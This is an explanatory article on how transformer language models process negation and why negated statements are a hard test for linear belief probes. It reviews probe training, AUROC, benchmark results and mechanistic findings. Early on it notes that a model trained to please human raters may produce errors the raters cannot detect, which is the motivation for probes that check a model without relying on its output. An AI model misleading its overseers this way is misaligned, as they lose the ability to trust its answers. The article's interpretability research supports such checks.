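# How Transformers Represent Negation, and What This Means for Belief Probes

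## What does it mean for a model to represent a negated statement?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes a sentence, each layer computes long lists of numbers, which anyone running the model can record. A belief probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and returns a score, which researchers interpret as whether the model believes the sentence is true. Negation is a demanding test for these probes because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" share almost all their words and have the same subject matter, but one is true and the other is false.

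People want belief probes because a model's answers are an unreliable guide to what it has learned. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model that learns to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and that one that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. A working probe would give developers a second way to assess what the model has learned, without depending on its output.

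### How a transformer builds an activation

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a starting vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at one token position after one layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write each layer's revision as two additions:

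h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it can attend to and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Both steps add to the position's vector rather than replacing it, so an activation deep in the model is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added at that position.

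Attention in these models lets each position draw on all earlier positions but no later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Inserting "not" after "is" in "Paris is in France" therefore doesn't change the activations at "Paris" or "is" at any layer. The model can first combine the negation with the country at "France". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) documents one step of that combination, in which attention carries the representation of "not" to the position of the concept it negates.

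An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives another reason to probe the end of a statement. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a few city statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved its activations, and copied them one at a time into the Chicago run, recording how far each copy pushed the answer towards TRUE. Copies had an effect in three places: at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model gathers a summary of the whole statement, including its truth, at the end of the statement. This summarising depended more on context in the largest LLaMA-2 model, so probing at the full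 stop is a good default but not a fixed rule.

### How researchers train and score a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation h into a single number:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a direction in activation space, w · h measures how far the activation h extends along it, and b shifts the threshold. The logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, usable as a probability. To train the probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, run the model on them, and save the activations at one layer and one token. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that best predict the labels. A simpler method, which needs no optimisation, sets w to the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. Neither method changes the language model. If true and false statements separate along w, then w is a truth direction.

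A probe's accuracy on statements outside the training set depends on both its direction and its threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the direction. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Adding 10 to every score would not change it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that the probe separates the statements perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores.

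A probe's AUROC can be misleading when it is calculated on affirmative and negated statements together. A probe that is perfect on affirmative statements and inverted on negated ones can have a pooled AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses a truth probe on Qwen3-32B, avoids this problem by reporting separate AUROCs for affirmative and negated statements, both of which are 1.0.

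AUROC can also show that a probe has picked up the wrong thing. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested six models on statements with and without a closing full stop. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and AUROC averaged 0.534 on the starting vectors, before any layer had run. This small effect can only come from the identity of the words. With the full stop, the last token was the same in both members of a pair and the starting vectors gave 0.500, so any later separation must come from information that the layers brought to that token.

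### Why decoding is not use

A probe's high accuracy shows that an activation contains information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in the test data, but the model's later layers may not use that information. For example, Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a probe can decode even though later layers don't use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers removed properties that probes had decoded well, and the models' performance did not necessarily drop by much.

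Testing whether a model uses a probe's direction requires changing the model's activations along that direction. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements and measured what fraction of the normal gap between false and true statements this closed in the model's answers. They trained the probes on statements about cities and intervened on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction closed 0.13 of the gap and the difference-in-means direction closed 0.77. This difference could not be predicted from the probes' accuracy, because both had classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

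The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses also appears in other kinds of model and task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the activations at those positions, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that only some of the features a probe relies on also drive the model's behaviour. Deleting those features changed the output substantially more often than deleting an equal number that only the probe used. Showing that a probe reads a model's beliefs would require causal evidence of this kind, and probably other evidence too.

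### Negation as an operator

In logic, negation is an operator that takes a statement and returns one with the opposite truth value. It also applies to its own output, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) notes, so two negations cancel. A statement's base proposition is the statement without its negation, and its polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated.

English speakers negate in several ways, using "not" and "never", quantifiers such as "nobody", verbs ("the train failed to arrive") and prefixes ("unhappy"). In *Recent advances in processing negation*, Morante and Blanco (2020) cite counts in which between 9% and 32% of sentences in English collections contain negation, depending on the domain.

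A negation also has a scope, the part of the meaning that it denies. In Morante and Blanco's example, "This camera doesn't take good pictures in low light", the scope covers the whole claim, and the sentence is true if any part of the claim is false. A reader will usually take the sentence to deny one part, and conclude either that the pictures are bad or that the camera needs more light. Sometimes the scope itself is unclear. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or only that some people stayed.

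Negating a word with a prefix can differ logically from negating a sentence with "not". "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one is true. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false, since a man may be neither. Most people would say the same of "happy" and "unhappy". It can also be hard to tell which sentences are negative. The logician Gottlob Frege asked which of "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever" and "Christ is mortal" expresses the negative thought, and we can't tell from the wording.

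Researchers who build truth probes have mostly avoided these difficulties. Marks and Tegmark wrote statements on the template "The city of X is in Y" and made a second set by inserting "not". This guarantees that each statement and its negation are contradictories and that the negation has a clear scope, but results on these sets provide little evidence about negation expressed by "failed to" or "unhappy".

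### Four statements about one city

Crossing polarity with the truth of the base proposition gives four cases:

| Statement | Base proposition | Polarity | Statement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | affirmative | true |
| Paris is in Spain | false | affirmative | false |
| Paris is not in France | true | negated | false |
| Paris is not in Spain | false | negated | true |

A statement's truth value is determined by whether its base proposition is true and whether the statement is negated. Half of the statements with a true base proposition are true, and so are half of the negated ones, so either fact alone predicts the truth value with only 50% accuracy. Let B be +1 for a true base proposition and −1 for a false one, and let P be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth value is then the product B × P, a pattern known as exclusive or (XOR).

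A linear probe cannot compute the product of B and P from an activation that contains them only as two separate quantities, with nothing else relevant. It could only compute αB + βP + γ, which would have to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The two true statements require α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0, which add up to γ > 0. The two false ones require −α + β + γ < 0 and α − β + γ < 0, which add up to γ < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. So if a linear probe sorts all four statements correctly, some nonlinear step inside the model must already have combined the country with the "not".

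The model need not have worked out the truth of the statement for any purpose. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained a probe on LLaMA-2-13B to detect the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not". The probe detected it almost perfectly, even though this combination has no evident use. The model had combined the two features, but perhaps only as a by-product of other computation.

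Word association is a rival signal that behaves like B. "Paris" and "France" occur together in text regardless of the words between them. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of statements about cities with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to their text, and found a correlation of +0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. The model rated France the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked this kind of plausibility would look like a truth probe on affirmative statements but not on negated ones.

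### Three kinds of negation symmetry

The idea that a statement and its negation have opposite values in the model covers three different assumptions, which concern probabilities, scores and transfer.

Probability symmetry requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. Contrast-consistent search, developed by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe without truth labels by rewarding scores that obey this rule. The rule follows from probability theory, but only when exactly one of the two statements must be true. A person can be neither happy nor unhappy, so the probabilities of "she is happy" and "she is unhappy" may correctly sum to less than one.

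Score symmetry requires the probe's score to change sign between a statement and its negation. This is a weaker condition than requiring their probabilities to sum to one. Because σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, the probabilities sum to one exactly when the scores are equal and opposite. Scores of +3 and −0.2 differ in sign but give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) measures a similar property. It compares the scores of a statement and its negation twice, first with "Yes" appended to both and then with "No", and requires the difference to have the same sign both times. Score symmetry also assumes that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line, which may be too simple. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds separate directions for "is true" and "is false" across 16 models, and they are not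 exact opposites.

Transfer symmetry requires that a direction separating true from false affirmative statements also separate true from false negated ones. Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't ensure this. An affirmative statement is true exactly when its base proposition is true, so the probe may learn the truth of the statement, the truth of the base proposition, or a mixture. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report that the direction separating true from false statements differs between affirmative and negated statements in models from both the LLaMA and Gemma families. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found a direction with an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

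Three invented probes show how far these assumptions can come apart. All of them rank "in France" above "in Spain".

| Probe responds to | in France (true) | in Spain (false) | not in France (false) | not in Spain (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| truth, plus 5 for any "not" | +2 | −2 | +3 | +7 |
| word association, plus 5 if affirmative, minus 5 if negated | +7 | +3 | −3 | −7 |

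The truth probe meets all three conditions. If we add 5 to its score whenever a statement contains "not", the probabilities no longer sum to about 1 (they sum to 1.83 for France and 1.12 for Spain), and the France score no longer changes sign. The negated statements are still ranked correctly, with an AUROC of 1, so transfer symmetry holds. The association probe's scores change sign for both countries, and its probabilities sum to 1.05 and 0.95, close enough to 1 to pass a casual check, but it ranks the negated statements exactly backwards. Subtracting each polarity's average score would reveal this failure, because only the word association would remain, and that does not change sign when "not" appears.

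## How often do language models get negation wrong?

Measured error rates on negated sentences range from 0% to 100%, and a single model can reach both extremes on different sentences. The rates vary partly because a wrong answer can have several causes. The model may lack the relevant fact. It may be biased towards one answer, such as "False", whatever the question. It may output a word that usually appears with the subject, as "France" does with "Paris". Or it may process "not" incorrectly. Researchers have worked for years on tests that separate these causes, with mixed success.

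### The first fill-in-the-blank tests

The early evidence comes mostly from BERT, a Google transformer that fills in a hidden word. Unlike the models in the previous section, it can use the words on both sides of the gap. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took an existing collection of factual sentences with gaps, such as "Birds can ___", and negated the templates by hand to produce 42,867 negated sentences. If a model processes "not", its first choice for the gap should usually change. On the largest group of facts, BERT-large, the larger of two BERT models, kept the same first choice 45% of the time. ELMo, an older model that isn't a transformer, did so 89% of the time. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot".

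Kassner and Schütze also compared the models' full rankings of candidate words. In most groups of facts, inserting "not" changed the ranking less than asking the same question about a different subject, for example Newton's birthplace instead of Einstein's. There were exceptions, such as "Lexus is not owned by ___", for which BERT-large's first choice was Ferrari, although it had correctly given Toyota for the affirmative sentence.

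Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took sentences from psychology experiments and compared the probabilities BERT gave to two completions, such as "bird" and "tree" for "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". The true word got the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so BERT was consistently giving the associated word the higher probability. Its affirmative answers show that it had linked robins with birds, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors. The original experiment found a similar pattern in people, whose brains still responded to "bird" as an expected ending of "A robin is not a" about 400 milliseconds after the word appeared.

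BERT did much better on a few negated sentences that people might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large preferred the true ending in all of these, but in none of the negated sentences designed to sound less natural. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in training text. If so, neither BERT's success on them nor its failure on the robin sentences is good evidence of whether it can process "not".

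### Were the tests fair?

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected that "Birds cannot fly" is sometimes a reasonable thing to write. Someone watching ostriches might say it, and it could appear in a quiz or a novel. Nothing in the prompt tells a text-predicting model that the experimenter wants a fact about birds in general. Negated prompts also have many more true completions. Only a few words truthfully complete "A robin is a ___", but thousands complete "A robin is not a ___". The probability of a true answer is therefore spread over many words, and the associated word, "bird", can still rank first.

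Gubelmann and Handschuh instead put the necessary information into the text. For example, "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail" might be followed by "However, she does like to" and a blank for the verb. Almost any verb fits except "sail", which the model needs no outside knowledge to rule out. They concluded that earlier work had underestimated these models' grasp of negation.

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, reran part of this test and found that the results depended heavily on other words in the sentences. The affirmative and negated versions used different verbs ("tries to" and "doesn't like to"), and some included "really" or "does". With both of those words in the second sentence, BERT-large repeated the verb that the negation ruled out 96.3% of the time, almost as often as in the affirmative version (100%). RoBERTa-large, a related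 model, went from 99.8% to 55.9%. The test also counted a different verb as a success, but RoBERTa-large repeated the verb only 31.8% of the time in one affirmative version, so avoiding it after a negation was weak evidence that the model had handled the negation.

Kletz and colleagues therefore kept only examples in which the model repeated the verb when neither sentence contained a negation. Then they negated one sentence, which made repetition contradictory. As controls, they negated both sentences, which makes repetition natural again, or inserted "very" instead of "not", which should change little. Only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should. BERT-large avoided the verb after a single negation but failed the controls, so its apparent success probably wasn't due to processing negation. Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection to the design of the early tests seems right to me, but even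 with the improved design, all four models still ranked the contradictory verb first in a significant share of cases.

### Larger models and negation

BERT is small by current standards, and it fills gaps in a text, while later models continue one. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models of this later kind on six negation benchmarks. One benchmark gives the model an unfinished negated statement, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and measures how much of the weight of its top predictions falls on known wrong words, such as "drug" and "medicine". This error score was 0.083 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and 0.172 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Among the smaller models tested, the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best. Researchers use the term inverse scaling for this pattern,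 in which larger models do worse.

A larger model can have a higher error score without processing "not" any worse. A model that has learned more about ibuprofen will associate it more strongly with "drug", which can raise its error score. Truong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that larger models memorise more of their training data. The score also counts only a fixed list of wrong words, so a small model can do well by predicting something irrelevant.

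Results were different on tests of reasoning. In one, the model reads two sentences, at least one of them negated, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 scored 27%, below the 33% expected from guessing. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, scored 64%, and 67% when the prompt mentioned that the task involved negation. But InstructGPT did worse than chance on questions such as whether "The man does not own a dog" implies that he does not own a mammal. Truong and colleagues suspect that it relied on knowing that dogs are mammals and missed that negation reverses the direction of the inference. Instruction training also didn't help with the ibuprofen-style sentences, where InstructGPT's error score was 0.195, slightly higher than GPT-3's.

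### When a bias looks like understanding

A true-or-false test seems to avoid the problem of too many possible answers, but a model can then score well by favouring one of the two. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, made this visible with 381,300 sentences generated from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. They crossed polarity with the truth of the base proposition, as in the four Paris statements. "Bills are commonly part of birds" is true and "Bills are never part of birds" is false, and the same sentences about human bodies have the opposite values. The table gives accuracy in per cent. (About 5% of the sentences concern antonyms and don't follow the labels in the column headings.)

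| Model | Affirmative, true | Affirmative, false | Negated, false | Negated, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 96.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 99.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 83.1 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 2.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 86.1 | 94.6 | 96.1 | 6.2 |

LLaMA-65B, a base model, answered "True" to nearly everything. Vicuna and Flan-T5, which had further training on conversations or instructions, could tell true affirmative sentences from false ones, but they answered "False" to almost every negated sentence. Flan-T5 would have scored 96% on a benchmark that only negated true facts, where "False" is always the correct answer, and this bias could have been mistaken for an excellent grasp of negation.

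### Answering correctly and writing the opposite

Whether a model gets a fact right can also depend on the form of the task. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected 4,000 commonsense facts, half of them negative, in *Say What You Mean!*. They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether lions live in the ocean, and also asked them to write a true sentence from the keywords "lion, located at, ocean". With two worked examples in the prompt, one version of InstructGPT answered 86.1% of the questions about negative facts correctly but included a negation in only 48.7% of its sentences about them. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the figures were 81.0% and 15.9%. The gap was smaller in ChatGPT, which reached 85.7% and 78.4% with ten examples.

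The models answered the questions correctly, so ignorance wasn't the main cause of their errors. Working from keywords wasn't much of an obstacle either, since InstructGPT's accuracy fell by only about four points when it had to answer yes or no from keywords. Word association explains some of the errors. Three of the best models did worst on negative facts whose keywords often occur together in text, and models given "worm" and "bird" tended to write "worms can eat birds". The models also generally tended to write affirmative sentences, a tendency Chen and colleagues reduced by putting more negative examples in the prompt.

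Chen and colleagues call the gap a "belief conflict" and treat the yes-or-no answer as the model's belief, which is a choice of definition. The experiment shows that two ways of asking give different answers, but it doesn't establish that either is a better measure of what the model believes.

### Results from 2026

The failures continue in much newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues published a benchmark of 105,048 paired questions, some of them about images or fictional worlds. A typical pair is "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and other versions use "isn't", "never" and "by no means". They counted only cases in which the model answered the original question correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors.

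The eight models repeated their original answer to between 37% and 71% of the negated questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Both are commercial models, but neither is its developer's most capable. When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. Larger models repeated their answers less often, unlike in the 2023 results. Google's Gemma 3 did so in 61% of cases with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion.

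Two patterns suggest that "not" competes with other influences on the answer. When the question was negated, the open models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. Models also favoured certain answers to negated questions, and did worse when the favoured answer was the original one, which they needed to avoid. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when its favoured answer differed from the original, but in only 34% when the two were the same.

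Gubelmann and Handschuh's point about context applies here too. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model trained to be helpful might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the more likely question. Yoon and colleagues filtered out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones. Their percentages therefore measure how often models answer as though "not" were absent, which is not quite the same as how often models are unable to process it.

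The wording of the negation still matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly between negation with a prefix and negation with "not", even when the content is the same. It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. A model that endorsed everything would also reach 100%, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the models failed to process negation or were biased towards agreeing.

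### Does training on negated text help?

Training on negated sentences easily raises scores. After García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna on part of their dataset, it scored 95.7% on the rest, whereas human testers agreed with the labels about 90% of the time. They then varied the training data to find out what the model had learned. When trained only on affirmative sentences, it scored 95.7% on affirmative sentences and about 6% on negated ones. When trained only on negated sentences, it scored 96% on negated sentences and 4.5% on affirmative ones. In both cases the model had learned which words go with "True" and gave the same answer whether or not the sentence contained a negation.

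Training on both affirmative and negated sentences helped, but how well the training generalized depended on which negations it included. Vicuna trained on affirmative sentences and on negations of only part of a clause ("Bricks are made of clay in no context") scored 95% on sentences that negate the whole clause ("Kissing is not commonly done by engineers"). With the two types of negation swapped, it scored 35%. Success on one form of negation therefore doesn't guarantee success on another. Kassner and Schütze had earlier trained BERT to label sentences in a small artificial language as true or false, and it reached 100% on sentences it hadn't seen. But every negation in that language had the form "x is not a", so the result doesn't show that BERT could handle other forms.

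Yoon and colleagues found a different shortcut after training Gemma 3-12B to change its answer when a question is negated. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised the rate of changed answers from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, but the model then gave the same answer to about 92% of the negated questions in a typical category. When that answer was the one to avoid, the model did worse than before training. Their own method amplifies the shift that "not" already causes in the model's predictions until an alternative overtakes the original answer. This method also reached 97%, kept the answers varied, and raised the rate from 47% to 85% on five benchmarks not used in training.

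### Why negation is hard to learn from text

Kassner and Schütze suggest that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in their training data. But Chen and colleagues cite counts in which 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general-purpose text contain a negation. People do seldom write down obvious negative facts, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. This is an example of reporting bias, people's tendency to write about what is worth mentioning and leave out what everyone knows.

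One experiment directly tests whether models get negation wrong because it is rare in their training data, but the result is hard to interpret. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on their artificial language, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. It memorised about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only 20% of new ones right, whether affirmative or negated. Balancing the data was evidently not enough, but the model did just as badly on affirmative sentences, so the experiment may reveal more about BERT's difficulty in generalising from a small artificial language than about negation.

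The training task is another likely cause, because "not" often barely narrows down which words come next. After "Lexus is not owned by", a car maker is still a good guess. Ettinger argues that training therefore does little to teach a model what negation means, and so do García-Ferrero and colleagues. Standard datasets may also have contributed. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An analysis of negation in natural language understanding corpora*, found that a reader can often ignore the negations in such datasets and still make the right prediction. Transformers trained on them did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially when the negation was important to the answer.

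### Why a wrong answer doesn't show that the representation is missing

A model answers with the highest-scoring candidate, so negation can change the scores without changing the answer. Suppose "Madrid" starts with a score of 10 and "Paris" with 4, and adding "not" to the prompt lowers the score of "Madrid" by 4. "Madrid" still leads by 6 to 4, so the model gives the same answer as it would if it had ignored "not".

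Yoon and colleagues found evidence of this inside Gemma 3-12B. One of its attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) attends to the words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". When the model handled the negation correctly, "not" reduced the share of attention going to those words from 36% to 9%. When the model failed, the share fell less, from 38% to 17%. Doubling the changes that "not" caused in a selected group of neurons cut repetition among the failures from 100% to 59%, so weakness in those neurons alone leaves more than half of the failures unexplained. *How Language Models Process Negation* attributes the failures more to a shortcut in late layers, which can override a negation that the model has already represented.

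Kletz and colleagues cite earlier probing studies that detected a negation from the activations at the verb, its subject and its object, and found stronger traces of it at words inside the negation's scope. Models can therefore carry information about a "not" even when it doesn't seem to affect their answers. But detecting that a sentence contains "not" is much easier than working out whether the negated sentence is true, which requires the model to combine the negation with what it negates.

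## How does a transformer combine "not" with what it negates?

Researchers have plenty of evidence that transformers register negation words. The evidence that transformers also use these words to change a sentence's meaning is newer and comes from fewer models, because gathering it requires experiments that alter activations as well as read them.

### Detecting "not" is the easy part

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, trained classifiers to tell sentences like "The project is successful" from sentences like "The project is not successful". The classifiers used each sentence's final-layer activations, averaged over all its tokens, and were about 93% accurate for BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet. Classifiers that told the present tense from the past were at least as accurate. Because the average includes the activation at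 "not", the negation classifiers could succeed even if "not" had no effect on the activations at other tokens.

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) avoided that problem in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*. They took 80,000 English sentences, half of them containing "not", and picked one other word at random from each. They then trained a small neural network to predict from that word's activation whether the sentence contained "not". Its accuracy was 72% to 77% across four BERT-type models. At equal distances from "not", accuracy was about three percentage points higher for words inside the negation's scope than for words outside it, which suggested that the models keep track of scope.

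A control experiment on RoBERTa-large weakened that conclusion. Kletz and colleagues trained the same kind of network to detect "house", "often", "big" and "wrote", and it scored 75% to 81%, compared with 77% for "not". All four words left stronger traces within their own clause than outside it, and for three of them the gap was larger than for "not" (although the gaps aren't strictly comparable). An activation apparently carries traces of nearby words in general, including words like "house" that don't reverse the meaning of anything.

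Kletz and colleagues also looked for a grammatical effect of negation. English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books". They hid words like "any" and "some" and trained a network to predict, from the activation at another word, which type was hidden. Accuracy was only 57% to 69%, but it was again higher for words inside the negation's scope, by up to 9 points. The activations therefore seem to reflect a grammatical effect of "not" on the rest of the sentence, but a model could learn which words may follow "not" without learning how it affects truth.

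Altering activations gives stronger evidence that models use the signal. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, averaged the difference between a model's activations on 150 negated sentences and on their affirmative counterparts. They then added a multiple of this average difference to the activations of new sentences that the model was asked to translate. When six models translated from English into Vietnamese, adding the difference turned 87% to 99% of affirmative sentences into negated ones, and subtracting it removed the negation from 77% to 95% of negated sentences. Random directions almost never had either effect. An average difference computed from English sentences also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese ones, though less reliably in some models.

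Subtracting the direction can reverse a negation even when the translation has no separate word for "not". The models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with antonyms or negative prefixes, such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them. But translation mainly requires carrying the negation over into the other language. A model can translate "Paris is not in France" perfectly without working out whether the sentence is true, so the experiment shows that models use a negation signal but not that they can reason with it.

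### Two ways to process "not an amphibian"

*How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhejian Zhou and colleagues, tests models on pairs of prompts in which "not" changes the right answer. A typical pair is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the expected answer is "dog", and "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", where it is "frog". The dataset contains 162 such pairs, each in four wordings.

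Language models recall many of the facts that researchers have studied by something like addition. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", both "Colosseum" and "country" make "Italy" more likely, and the model can add their contributions. This doesn't work for negation, because "not" can precede almost any concept and favours no particular animal. In "not an amphibian", "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely, and adding the contribution of "not" still gives "frog".

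Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could reach "dog". Under suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation, which raises the scores of animals that aren't amphibians. This representation depends on the combination of the two words, much as the truth of each of the four Paris statements depends on the combination of its polarity and base proposition.

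Zhou and colleagues used two measures to find out whether the models respond to "not" at all. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer scores higher than the right answer to the other prompt in the pair. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" raises the score of "dog" relative to that of "frog", even if "frog" still scores higher. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for six base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last column gives the result of an intervention on late layers, described below.

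| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The models got about half of the negated prompts wrong, but the scores almost always moved in the right direction. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with randomly chosen words, the average shift was never as large in 500 attempts per model, so the effect is not due to chance. However, sensitivity counts even a tiny shift as a success, and some of the shift may come from "indeed", which could make "frog" more likely than it would be in a plain affirmative sentence.

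### From "not" to the answer, layer by layer

Zhou and colleagues then traced the computation in detail, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

The process starts at the negated phrase. By about layer 4, a linear classifier could distinguish prompts containing "not" from those containing "indeed" almost perfectly, using the activation at the end of "amphibian". Attention must have brought this information there. But at this point the model may only have added a marker for "not" to its representation of "amphibian", which would be enough for the classifier to succeed.

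The model predicts the next word from the last position in the prompt, so the result has to reach that position. To find the layers responsible, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at the last position in a few neighbouring layers at a time, letting it attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker that carries no meaning. This is a fairly gentle intervention, since 64% to 80% of the last position's attention already goes to these two tokens in the models. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14. In a second test, they replaced the attention output in a few layers with the output from the affirmative prompt, and this also pointed to the middle layers.

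Zhou and colleagues examined what attention carries to the last position using the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final one and lists the words it would make most and least likely. For "not gas" the top words included "solid", and for "not in Asia" they included "America". A language model then checked the top ten words from each of layers 10 to 18 and found at least one related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the examples, most often at layer 14. Among the words that attention made least likely, it found some related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in more than 30% of the examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both construction and suppression, and that construction is more important.

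The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because each example had 90 chances to match, ten words from each of nine layers, and needed only one related word. Affirmative prompts might also bring up many of these related words, since "solid" is strongly associated with "gas", and "America" with "Asia", with or without negation. Running the same search on affirmative prompts would show how many of the matches depend on negation. The experiment that disabled attention doesn't have this problem, so the evidence that layer 14 matters is stronger than the evidence about what happens there.

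In later layers, MLPs turn the result into an answer. To see how, Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, a direction at layer 21 raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe". For things that are not biodegradable, another raised the score of "plastic". These examples fit construction well, but Zhou and colleagues inspected only about 20 prompts by hand and found such directions for eight of them.

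### Late layers can override the negation

Disabling attention around layer 17 raised accuracy on negated prompts, the opposite of what happened around layer 14. Some attention heads around layer 17 were apparently raising the score of "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", regardless of "not". Zhou and colleagues call them shortcut heads.

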